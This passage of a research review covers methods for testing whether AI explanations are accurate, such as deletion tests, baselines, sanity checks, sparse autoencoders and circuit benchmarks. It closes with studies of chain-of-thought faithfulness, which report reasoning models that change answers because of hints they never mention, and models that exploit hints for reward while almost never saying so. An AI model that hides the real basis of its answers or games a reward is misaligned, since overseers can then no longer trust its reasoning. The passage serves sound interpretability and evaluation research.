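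ROAR scores can also improve for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed heatmaps without using the model or the data, which could not add information about the model's decisions, yet the ROAR scores often improved. The researchers traced this to a bias toward blurry heatmaps, which probably do well because they remove whole patches, leaving no neighboring pixels from which a network could infer the missing ones. This is consistent with an earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where smoothing one method's heatmaps was enough to match the ROAR results of the best methods. ROAR is good evidence that removing pixels without retraining the network is misleading, but its ranking of methods is less reliable.

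*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead trains the original model to handle deletions. It defines an attribution as faithful only if developers have trained the model to handle the input changes being tested and the attribution's scores predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance. This makes it possible to test the model actually in use, but it does not help someone auditing a model that is already finished.

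### Infidelity and stability

Deletion tests check only whether an explanation puts features in the right order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also checks the size of the scores. If Φ is the list of scores an explanation gives to the features and I is a change subtracted from the input x, then:

*infidelity = average over changes I of [I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²*

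The first term, I · Φ, multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds the results, which gives the fall in output that the explanation predicts. The term in parentheses is the actual fall. If an explanation implies that removing an applicant's low debt will lower the model's output by 30 points, but the output doesn't change, the squared error is 900. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of zero.

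Yeh and colleagues tested whether low infidelity helps people find the true reason for a classifier's decision. They paired pictures of birds and frogs with captions and trained one classifier that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people tried to tell from heatmaps whether a classifier had used the picture or the caption. They were right 88% of the time with heatmaps designed to minimize infidelity, against 47% to 53% with three standard methods. This is encouraging, but the researchers had defined infidelity by removing either the picture or the caption, so the low-infidelity heatmaps were designed to make the same distinction that participants were asked to make.

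The same paper measures stability, which is how much an explanation changes when the input barely does:

*max-sensitivity = largest value of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within a distance r of x*

High sensitivity is a warning sign if the model itself treats the two inputs alike. For example, two applicants with nearly identical finances and the same score should not receive completely different reasons. But low sensitivity is very weak evidence of accuracy because, as Yeh and colleagues note, the most stable explanation is a constant one. Some unstable explanations may also be accurate, since the reasons for a model's outputs can differ between similar cases if the model has sharp thresholds.

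Stability and accuracy do not always conflict. When Yeh and colleagues averaged gradient heatmaps over noisy copies of handwritten-digit images, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity fell from 4.12 to 1.84.

### One model with two correct rankings

Infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes, and this is more than a technical detail. Consider a lender that scores applicants by this formula:

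*f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5 × x₃*

Here x₁ and x₂ record whether each of two relatives guarantees the loan, and x₃ records whether the applicant has a steady job (1 for yes, 0 for no). The lender gives credit for only one guarantor. An applicant with two guarantors and a job has the input (1, 1, 1) and scores 1.5. An engineer explains this score with two methods, both using a baseline of 0.

| Feature | Score without it | Fall in score | Shapley value |
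|---|---|---|---|
| First guarantor | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second guarantor | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Steady job | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deleting one guarantor doesn't change the score because the other is enough. Each guarantor adds 1 point if included before the other and nothing if included after, so each has an average contribution, or Shapley value, of 0.5. The job adds 0.5 points in any order, so its Shapley value is also 0.5.

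Both methods are correct, but they measure different things. Deletion ranks the job first and assigns no importance to either guarantor, while the Shapley values rank all three equally. An applicant who wonders whether she can let one relative withdraw needs the deletion result. An applicant who wants to know how her 1.5 points compare with the zero she would get with no guarantor and no job may prefer the Shapley values, which divide the whole difference among the three features. Nobody can verify a statement that the job was "the most important feature" without a definition of importance.

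Infidelity does not settle the matter. These are its values for the two explanations, depending on which deletions the engineer uses:

| Deletions in the test | Infidelity of one-at-a-time scores (0, 0, 0.5) | Infidelity of Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Each single feature | 0 | 0.167 |
| Each pair of features | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Each single feature and each pair | 0.167 | 0.167 |
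| All three features at once | 1 | 0 |

Yeh and colleagues proved the general result behind this table. Scores from deleting one feature at a time have the lowest possible infidelity when the test also deletes one feature at a time. Shapley values have the lowest when the test deletes random groups of features with a particular set of probabilities, and gradients have the lowest when the changes are tiny. A developer could therefore choose the test that favors the explanation method she already uses. The deletion curve doesn't help either, because deleting the job first and then the guarantors gives the same AOPC, 0.625, as deleting both guarantors and then the job.

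### The choice of baseline

A tester who deletes a feature has to replace it with something, called a baseline. The choice of baseline can change the ranking even when the model is a simple weighted sum.

US lenders have to make this choice when they select reasons for a refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two example methods in the official interpretation of Regulation B. A lender may find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people at or slightly above the passing score or for all applicants. Suppose the score is twice a person's income in tens of thousands of dollars, plus her years of credit history. The lender refuses a woman who earns $30,000 and has four years of history.

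| Baseline | Average income | Average history | Points lost on income | Points lost on history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants just above the passing score | $40,000 | 9 years | 2 | 5 | Short credit history |
| All applicants | $60,000 | 6 years | 6 | 2 | Low income |

Both reasons accurately describe the same model. The first probably helps her more, because it compares her with people who barely got the loan.

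Images offer far more baselines. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared 11 of them, including black pixels, the average color, random noise, and local shuffling of pixels. They ranked more than 15 explanation methods by a deletion test on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking depended heavily on the baseline. They also proved that the best methods for a linear model can depend on the baseline. Integrated Gradients is among the best when the test replaces pixels with zero, and plain gradients are among the best when it adds random noise.

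Insertion tests do the reverse, starting with an image that contains only the baseline and restoring the most important pixels first. A good heatmap should make the classifier's score rise quickly. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were much more stable, but because of a flaw in the test. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so the test mostly favored heatmaps that quickly made the image look normal again.

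A good baseline would remove information and still leave a realistic image. None of the 11 did both well, and those that removed more information tended to produce less realistic images. The classifiers also confidently assigned a class to most images made entirely of baseline, so even a blank image is not neutral. A generative model can fill the gap with a realistic picture, but it may put back the information that was deleted. If a classifier recognizes a dog by the snow behind it, the generator will replace the deleted snow with more snow, and snow will seem not to have mattered. Picard and colleagues generated a separate baseline for each classifier, an image that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This baseline reduced the trade-off but did not remove it.

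### How often explanations disagree

Because of these choices, different methods can explain the same decision differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One participant had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

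Most of the data scientists did not compare the scores themselves, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They looked at which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest is:

*feature agreement = number of features in the top k of both explanations / k*

Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to be in the same position in both lists. If one explanation lists debt, income and age, and another lists income, debt and ZIP code, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0. Of the other measures, one compares signs, one compares both signs and ranks, one calculates the correlation between the two rankings, and one compares the relative order of each pair of features.

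The team applied six explanation methods to models for four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders (a negative correlation). Disagreement was generally worse for data on 1,000 German loan applicants, which has 20 features. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. Disagreement tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

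On images, agreement between explanation methods ranged from nearly complete to almost none. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by sampling, had a feature agreement of 0.95 when they scored large patches of each image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or did not know how to decide. This may be the most worrying result in the paper, because a lender whose staff choose between explanations by habit could easily end up with the one that is less embarrassing to the lender.

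The figures do not show how many explanations were wrong. In some conflicts both answers are correct, as with the guarantors, while others may come from errors. Agreement is equally ambiguous. Gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly on COMPAS, but SmoothGrad averages gradients, so it would tend to repeat their mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This might make models easier to explain, but agreement is less useful as independent evidence of accuracy once developers train for it.

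### How often the tests disagree

An accuracy test may not settle such conflicts, because the tests also conflict with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites research by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular accuracy metrics correlated only weakly, and the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. It recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that results can also conflict within a single test, with a method doing well when testers delete the most relevant features first and badly when they delete the least relevant first. This problem affects ROAR and most tests that don't retrain the model.

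Shanklin and colleagues proved that three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One is infidelity. The others apply to an explanation that simply names a set of features, R:

*comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)*

*sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R)*

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, which means the output depended on the named features, and low sufficiency, which means those features are nearly enough to produce the output. In the earlier example of the lender that accepts guarantors, one explanation of the 1.5-point score names only the first guarantor, and another names only the job.

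| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First guarantor | 0 | 0.5 |
| Steady job | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The job scores better on comprehensiveness, and the guarantor scores better on sufficiency. Repeating the tests on more applicants would not make the two results converge, because neither is a measurement error.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that deletion metrics for language models can unfairly penalize some methods, because the amount of information the test removes depends on how a method spreads its scores. It proposes adjusting for the expected information loss. This makes the comparison fairer, but testers still have to decide whether they are looking for a small set of sufficient words or for everything that influenced the output.

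### Testing one stated claim

Shanklin and colleagues disagree with researchers who have concluded from these conflicts that accuracy metrics are too unreliable for real use. They argue that the metrics all test whether a claim about the model's behavior is true, but that different metrics test different claims. A list of features, for example, could mean that the decision depended on those features, that they were enough to produce it, or that they account for most of the difference from some other applicant. Once somebody specifies the claim, the cases to compare and how to combine the results, the test has a definite answer.

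Shanklin and colleagues illustrate this with a procedure for choosing the reasons given in refusal letters. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed it, and the bank later sought a patent. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, calculates each factor's Shapley value against the profile of an approved applicant, and reports the factors with the largest values. The resulting claim is that these factors account for most of the gap between the two people's scores. Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure is equivalent to a particular accuracy test, and ask whether that test suits the legal duty to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. They conclude that the law and its purposes support some of the choices but leave others open.

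I find this defense convincing, but if the purpose of an explanation determines the test, a company can run several tests and then claim a purpose that fits one it passed. Organizations should therefore write down the claim and the baseline before testing, as the researchers in the house-price experiments did with their hypotheses.

The disagreements also matter less for the worst kind of false explanation, which cites a feature the model ignores. If a model ignores debt, changing debt has no effect, whatever the baseline and whichever other features the tester has already deleted, and debt's Shapley value against any fixed baseline is zero. The lender's claim that debt caused a refusal would fail every one of these tests, even though experts might disagree about how much each feature the model does use contributed. Shanklin and colleagues note that refusal letters are supposed to discourage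 discrimination, and that without an accuracy requirement a creditor could give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

If changing only debt alters the output, the model uses debt. If one such change has no effect, the model may ignore debt, or another feature may have made up for the change, as the second guarantor did for the first. A tester can reduce this doubt by changing debt in many applications and in combination with other features, but the number of combinations doubles with each feature added. A loan model with 20 features has about a million combinations, and a photograph has far too many to try.

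## Accuracy tests against a known answer

An engineer can tell whether an explanation is right if she already knows the model's true reason, but for a trained neural network she usually doesn't. Researchers therefore build a known reason into a model, as in the lender's small test model that uses only ZIP codes. They also destroy what a model has learned and check whether its explanations change. Both approaches avoid many of the disputes over baselines and metrics that complicate deletion tests.

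### Scrambling a network's weights

A network's weights are numbers set during training, and they hold everything it has learned about classifying images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. After each step, they made a new saliency map of the same image and measured how closely it resembled the original map. If the original map showed the trained network's reasons, the new one should look very different.

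Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps because the method multiplies gradients by the pixels' own values, which preserves the outline even when the gradients are noise. But the signs of the scores, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, soon bore no relation to the original signs.

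In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on small images of digits and clothes and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks had learned no real relationship between images and labels, and did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a digit's strokes, as if they explained the network's answer.

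Such maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects. An edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model, produces very similar pictures. A doctor who saw a CT scan with the organs outlined might easily mistake the outlines for the reason behind a diagnosis.

Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A map of random dots would pass if the dots changed with the model's weights. Plain gradients passed, but in Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiments they identified informative pixels no better than a random ranking did.

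Later researchers questioned how much a failure proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. If a photograph shows only one object, a trained network's map should highlight it, but a scrambled network's map may do the same because there is little else to highlight. The researchers made images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognize each. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that on images, every method that does not alter the gradient calculation responds to scrambling. Guided Backprop alters it by discarding negative values.

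The criticism shows that, on suitable tasks, Guided Backprop can reflect what a network has learned. But the original test used ordinary photographs, which are what most users have, and on those the method's maps could not be used to tell a trained network from a scrambled one.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers often want to explain what a language model represents internally as well as which words affected its output. The model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called an activation. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts. One hypothesis is that the model stores more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers.

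A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It learns a large dictionary of them and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few:

*activation ≈ z₁ × d₁ + z₂ × d₂ + … + zₘ × dₘ, with nearly every z equal to zero*

Here each d is a direction, or feature, and each z is how strongly it is active. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activation closely with few active features. Each feature then gets a label, such as "legal terminology", based on the text on which it is active. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They score a label by whether a language model can use it to predict where the feature will be active.

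Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the scrambling test to this method in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random copies scored lower than the trained originals.

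A random network can get a high score because it still preserves information about which word it received. A feature that is active only on the word "bank" is easy to label correctly, even if the network hasn't learned anything about banks. Heap and colleagues found that features throughout the random copies tended to respond to one or a few words. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single words, so the autoencoders may well have found something learned in those layers. The standard score did not measure this difference.

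In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders against features they had created. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time into artificial activations. They then trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, with the dictionary size and number of active features set to the correct values.

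| Autoencoder | True features recovered when all are equally common | True features recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three unsuccessful types still reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for about 67% of the variation when all features were equally common and 71% when some were rarer. Yet BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions in the easier setting. An autoencoder can therefore describe a model's activations quite accurately using concepts the model doesn't use.

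Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing specific facts. These results are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they seem, because one restricted version allowed each direction to move until its cosine similarity to the random starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, 36% of the direction's squared length can still come from learning, which leaves considerable room for meaningful features.

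### Planting a false cue

A deployed model may base its answers on a bad reason that nobody has noticed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained networks with this flaw. The networks learned to estimate age from X-rays of hands, and the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image from the youngest group. They did the same with a striped pattern and with a blurred background, and repeated the experiment on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

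To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% moved and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue. They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

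| Method | Faulty network, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | Normal network, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | No tag present: similarity between the two networks' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Guided Backprop has the best score in the first column, although it failed the original scrambling test. The next column shows that it also highlights the tag most strongly when the network ignores the tag. A tag has sharp edges, so a method that traces edges will highlight it whether or not the network used it. All four methods gave such false alarms to some degree, and all struggled to reveal the blurred background.

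The last column represents an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag and examines only X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert her to the tag. For three of the methods, the faulty and normal networks' maps were only weakly similar, but an engineer normally has no fault-free network for comparison, and a difference between two maps wouldn't tell her that a hospital tag was the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how far explanations from faulty and normal models diverge and argues, more optimistically, that some methods may detect unknown cues. Such divergence shows that the explanations contain useful information, but someone still has to recognize it.

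Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, and some received a warning about possible false cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
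|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the maps and concept scores made people a little more doubtful of the faulty model, but the median participant did not reject it with any method. With a warning, only TCAV led to rejection. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined in advance, so it can reveal a dependence on stripes, for example, only if the user thinks to test for them.

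### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee

Experiments with planted cues cover a few models at a time. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds together a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

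The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case in question, that the baseline includes some values outside the neighborhood of interest, and that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behavior near the case with straight-line behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

Suppose someone reads a feature's score and tries to decide between two claims about the model, such as that a higher income would raise an applicant's chances and that it would lower them. Specificity is the probability that she accepts the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true, each for the least favorable model. Under the assumptions above, any rule she uses to read the scores satisfies:

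*specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1*

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

A loan model with one feature shows why. If the baseline is an income of zero, completeness forces income's score to equal the model's output at the applicant's income minus its output at zero. Here are four possible models and an applicant who earns $50,000:

| Model | Output at $0 | Output at $50,000 | Output at $60,000 | Score for income | Effect of earning $10,000 more |
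|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 70 | +40 | +10 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 50 | +40 | −10 |
| C | 20 | 60 | 60 | +40 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 70 | 0 | +10 |

An applicant who sees a score of +40 for income cannot tell whether a raise would help her, hurt her or make no difference. If she sees a score of zero, she may conclude that income is irrelevant even if a raise would help. The scores are correct as comparisons with an income of zero, but she wants to know about incomes near her own.

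The proof concerns worst cases, and trained networks might rarely behave like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used explanations to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. Predictions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Those based on Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because these methods depend on the model's behavior near the case being explained.

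No method did well on images, but the features there were single pixels, and few people need to know what one pixel does. The results on tabular data are more relevant to a lender.

The theorem leaves several ways to get a reliable answer. For a linear model, the scores do show how each feature affects the output. For extremely small changes, the gradient is enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Answering the applicant's question takes only one extra run, with her income set to $60,000. Broader questions take more runs. In their example, a test of whether a model responds to small changes in any combination of ten features needs about 20,000 runs to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

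SHAP can still expose the lender's false explanation, because a feature the model ignores has an exact Shapley value of zero against a fixed baseline. A nonzero value for debt proves that the model uses debt somewhere, but not that slightly less debt would have changed this applicant's result.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. Suppose a bank trains two equally accurate models on the same records, and one relies mostly on debt and the other on ZIP code. A ranking that must put one feature first and stay the same for both models will be wrong about one of them. The bank can avoid this by explaining only the model it uses, but it should expect the explanation to change after retraining, even if the decisions barely do.

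### Models with a known mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that performs a task. A common task is to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers use patching to test whether a connection matters. They run the model on a sentence with different names, copy the value from that connection into the original run, and see whether the answer changes.

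Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods for finding circuits. For most of its models, nobody knows the true circuit, so the benchmark scores a proposed circuit by how much of the model's behavior it reproduces on its own:

*faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))*

Here m is how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, and "nothing" is the model with every component replaced. A perfect circuit scores 1. Mueller and colleagues calculated how far the scores of each method's circuits were from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

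They also trained a model, called InterpBench, to complete such sentences using a circuit they had specified. For this model, they could measure the probability that a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. The table compares these results with those for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the same task.

| Method | InterpBench, known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, unknown circuit (lower is better) |
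|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate of patching, using average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Gradient estimate of patching, using an altered sentence | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients applied to activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of connected components | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching did worse than chance on the known circuit but best on GPT-2. Across all ten methods that Mueller and colleagues tested on both models, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.03, and only about 0.35 without exact patching. A method's success on the known circuit therefore barely predicted its score on GPT-2.

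The cause of the mismatch is less clear. The two columns use different measures, and the score for GPT-2 depends on patching, which may favor methods that work the same way. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. Exact patching may have found GPT-2's true circuit, or just a set of connections that scores well on this measure.

The benchmark's other half tests whether part of a network stores a particular concept. One hypothesis is that language models add numbers as schoolchildren do, by carrying the one. To test it, researchers run a model on 17 + 25, which requires a carry. During the run, they replace the features thought to store the carry with their values from 30 + 47, which doesn't require one. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The strongest method overall, which learns its features with the hypothesis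 as a guide, produced the predicted answers in 65% of cases at its best layer in Llama-3.1 and 35% in Gemma-2. Carrying the one therefore explains at most part of how these models add, unless the method missed the right features. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw numbers in the activations.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports progress on both halves of the benchmark in a competition based on it. Combining several methods found better circuits, and more flexible, nonlinear methods were better at finding concepts. The second result calls for some caution, because a sufficiently flexible method might use the activations to construct a concept that the model itself never uses.

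### From planted reasons to real ones

A small change in a test can make a successful method perform poorly. In artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues created, the TopK autoencoder recovered nearly every feature at first, but fewer than half when some features became rarer, although the number of features and the size of the activations stayed the same. Real language models surely differ from either dataset much more than the two datasets differ from each other.

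Reasons planted in test models tend to be unusually simple. In one experiment, a visible hospital tag appeared in every training image of one class, and a faulty network relied on it heavily. A bank's model may instead combine dozens of weak signals, such as ZIP code, employer and length of residence, that together stand in for race. A method that finds the tag might miss this pattern. NIST also warns that people can manipulate explanations to mislead, so a method that works on honestly built test models may not work on a model whose developer wants to deceive.

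A failure on a planted reason is more informative, particularly if the test model resembles the real one. If a method cannot find a single strong cue, a bank needs a good argument for trusting it with many weak ones. The results for exact patching show that a sound method can also fail such a test. But a bank loses little by rejecting a sound method when others are available, and may lose a great deal by relying on an unsound one.

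A lender would probably get the most useful version of this test by training several copies of its own model on altered versions of its records. Some copies would rely on debt, some on ZIP code and some on a mixture of weaker signals, while debt and ZIP code would stay as closely correlated as they are among real applicants. Staff who did not know which copy was which would then use the explanations to identify the factors each one relied on. Their answers would give the lender an error rate, including false alarms. To apply that rate to the model it actually uses, the lender would have to assume that the factors behind that model's decisions are no harder to find than the ones it planted.

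## Accuracy tests of language models that explain themselves

Chatbots can now give anyone the two-way explanations that Phillips and colleagues listed in 2021 as a direction for future research. An applicant refused a loan could ask her bank's chatbot why, say she doesn't understand the answer, and get a simpler one that uses figures from her own application. This does more for the Meaningful principle than a saliency map or a list of Shapley values could. But language models write fluently whether or not what they write is true, and the applicant cannot tell from the conversation whether her debts or her ZIP code led to the refusal.

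A language model can explain its answer afterward, as a justification, or beforehand, as a chain of thought. The chain of thought is more likely to be accurate because the model generates its answer from all the text so far, including its own reasoning. That reasoning can affect the answer, while a later justification cannot. Many researchers also assume that the chain of thought is a way to interpret the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) disputes this assumption and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought made it, including 16 of 42 on medical AI.

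### The hint test

In the usual accuracy test, the tester adds a hint to a question, sees whether the answer changes, and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits the idea to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models difficult reasoning tasks with misleading cues, such as a suggested answer or worked examples whose answer was always A. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

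Young's own version has four steps:

1. Give the model a question with four options and record its answer.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question. The tester asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and the model now answers B after an explanation that discusses the chemistry but never mentions the professor. The chemistry was just as relevant the first time, so it doesn't account for the change.

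In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, mentioned hints that had changed their answers. The six kinds of hint were an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, hidden data about the question, a grading program, and information from unauthorized access. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness. Training that rewarded correct outcomes raised these rates only modestly before the gains leveled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less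 than 2% of the time.

### Switches that happen by chance

Some answers would have changed without the hint. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a model that is unsure of a question may switch to the hinted answer by chance. The hint didn't affect the answer in that case, but the test still counts a chain of thought that doesn't mention it as a failure.

Suppose that 120 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, that 20 of them would have switched by chance, and that 30 of the 120 mention the hint. The uncorrected rate is 30/120, or 25%. If none of the chance switches mentions the hint, the corrected rate is:

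*30 / (120 − 20) = 30%*

The condition matters because a chain of thought can mention a hint that had no effect, for example by noting the professor's opinion and then solving the problem independently. The tester knows roughly how many switches were due to chance but not which ones, so the same data allow other answers:

| Chance switches that mention the hint | Remaining switches that mention it | Corrected rate |
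|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| 5 of 20 | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| 20 of 20 | 10 of 100 | 10% |

A tester can estimate how many answers switch by chance by repeating the questions without a hint. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 198 graduate-level science questions in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. Anthropic's original test of this model, published in its system card (the report on testing that a developer releases with a model), used hints that pointed to the correct answer, so those 16 switches would have appeared to be caused by the hints. According to METR, Anthropic's later research corrects for guessing by assuming that every option is equally likely, which is inaccurate if a model has already ruled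 out one or two.

Young attributes every switch to the hint, although a model can also change its answer by chance. He used settings that reduce randomness, and his hints pointed to wrong answers, which a model is less likely to reach by trying again. Chance switches still affect the results more for weak hints than for strong ones. Models switched 3,232 of 5,976 answers when told that someone had taken the answer from the answer key without authorization, but only 650 when told that they had given the answer before. The same number of chance switches would make up a share of the second group about five times as large, which may explain part of the low rate that Young found for that hint.

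### What counts as mentioning a hint

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size.

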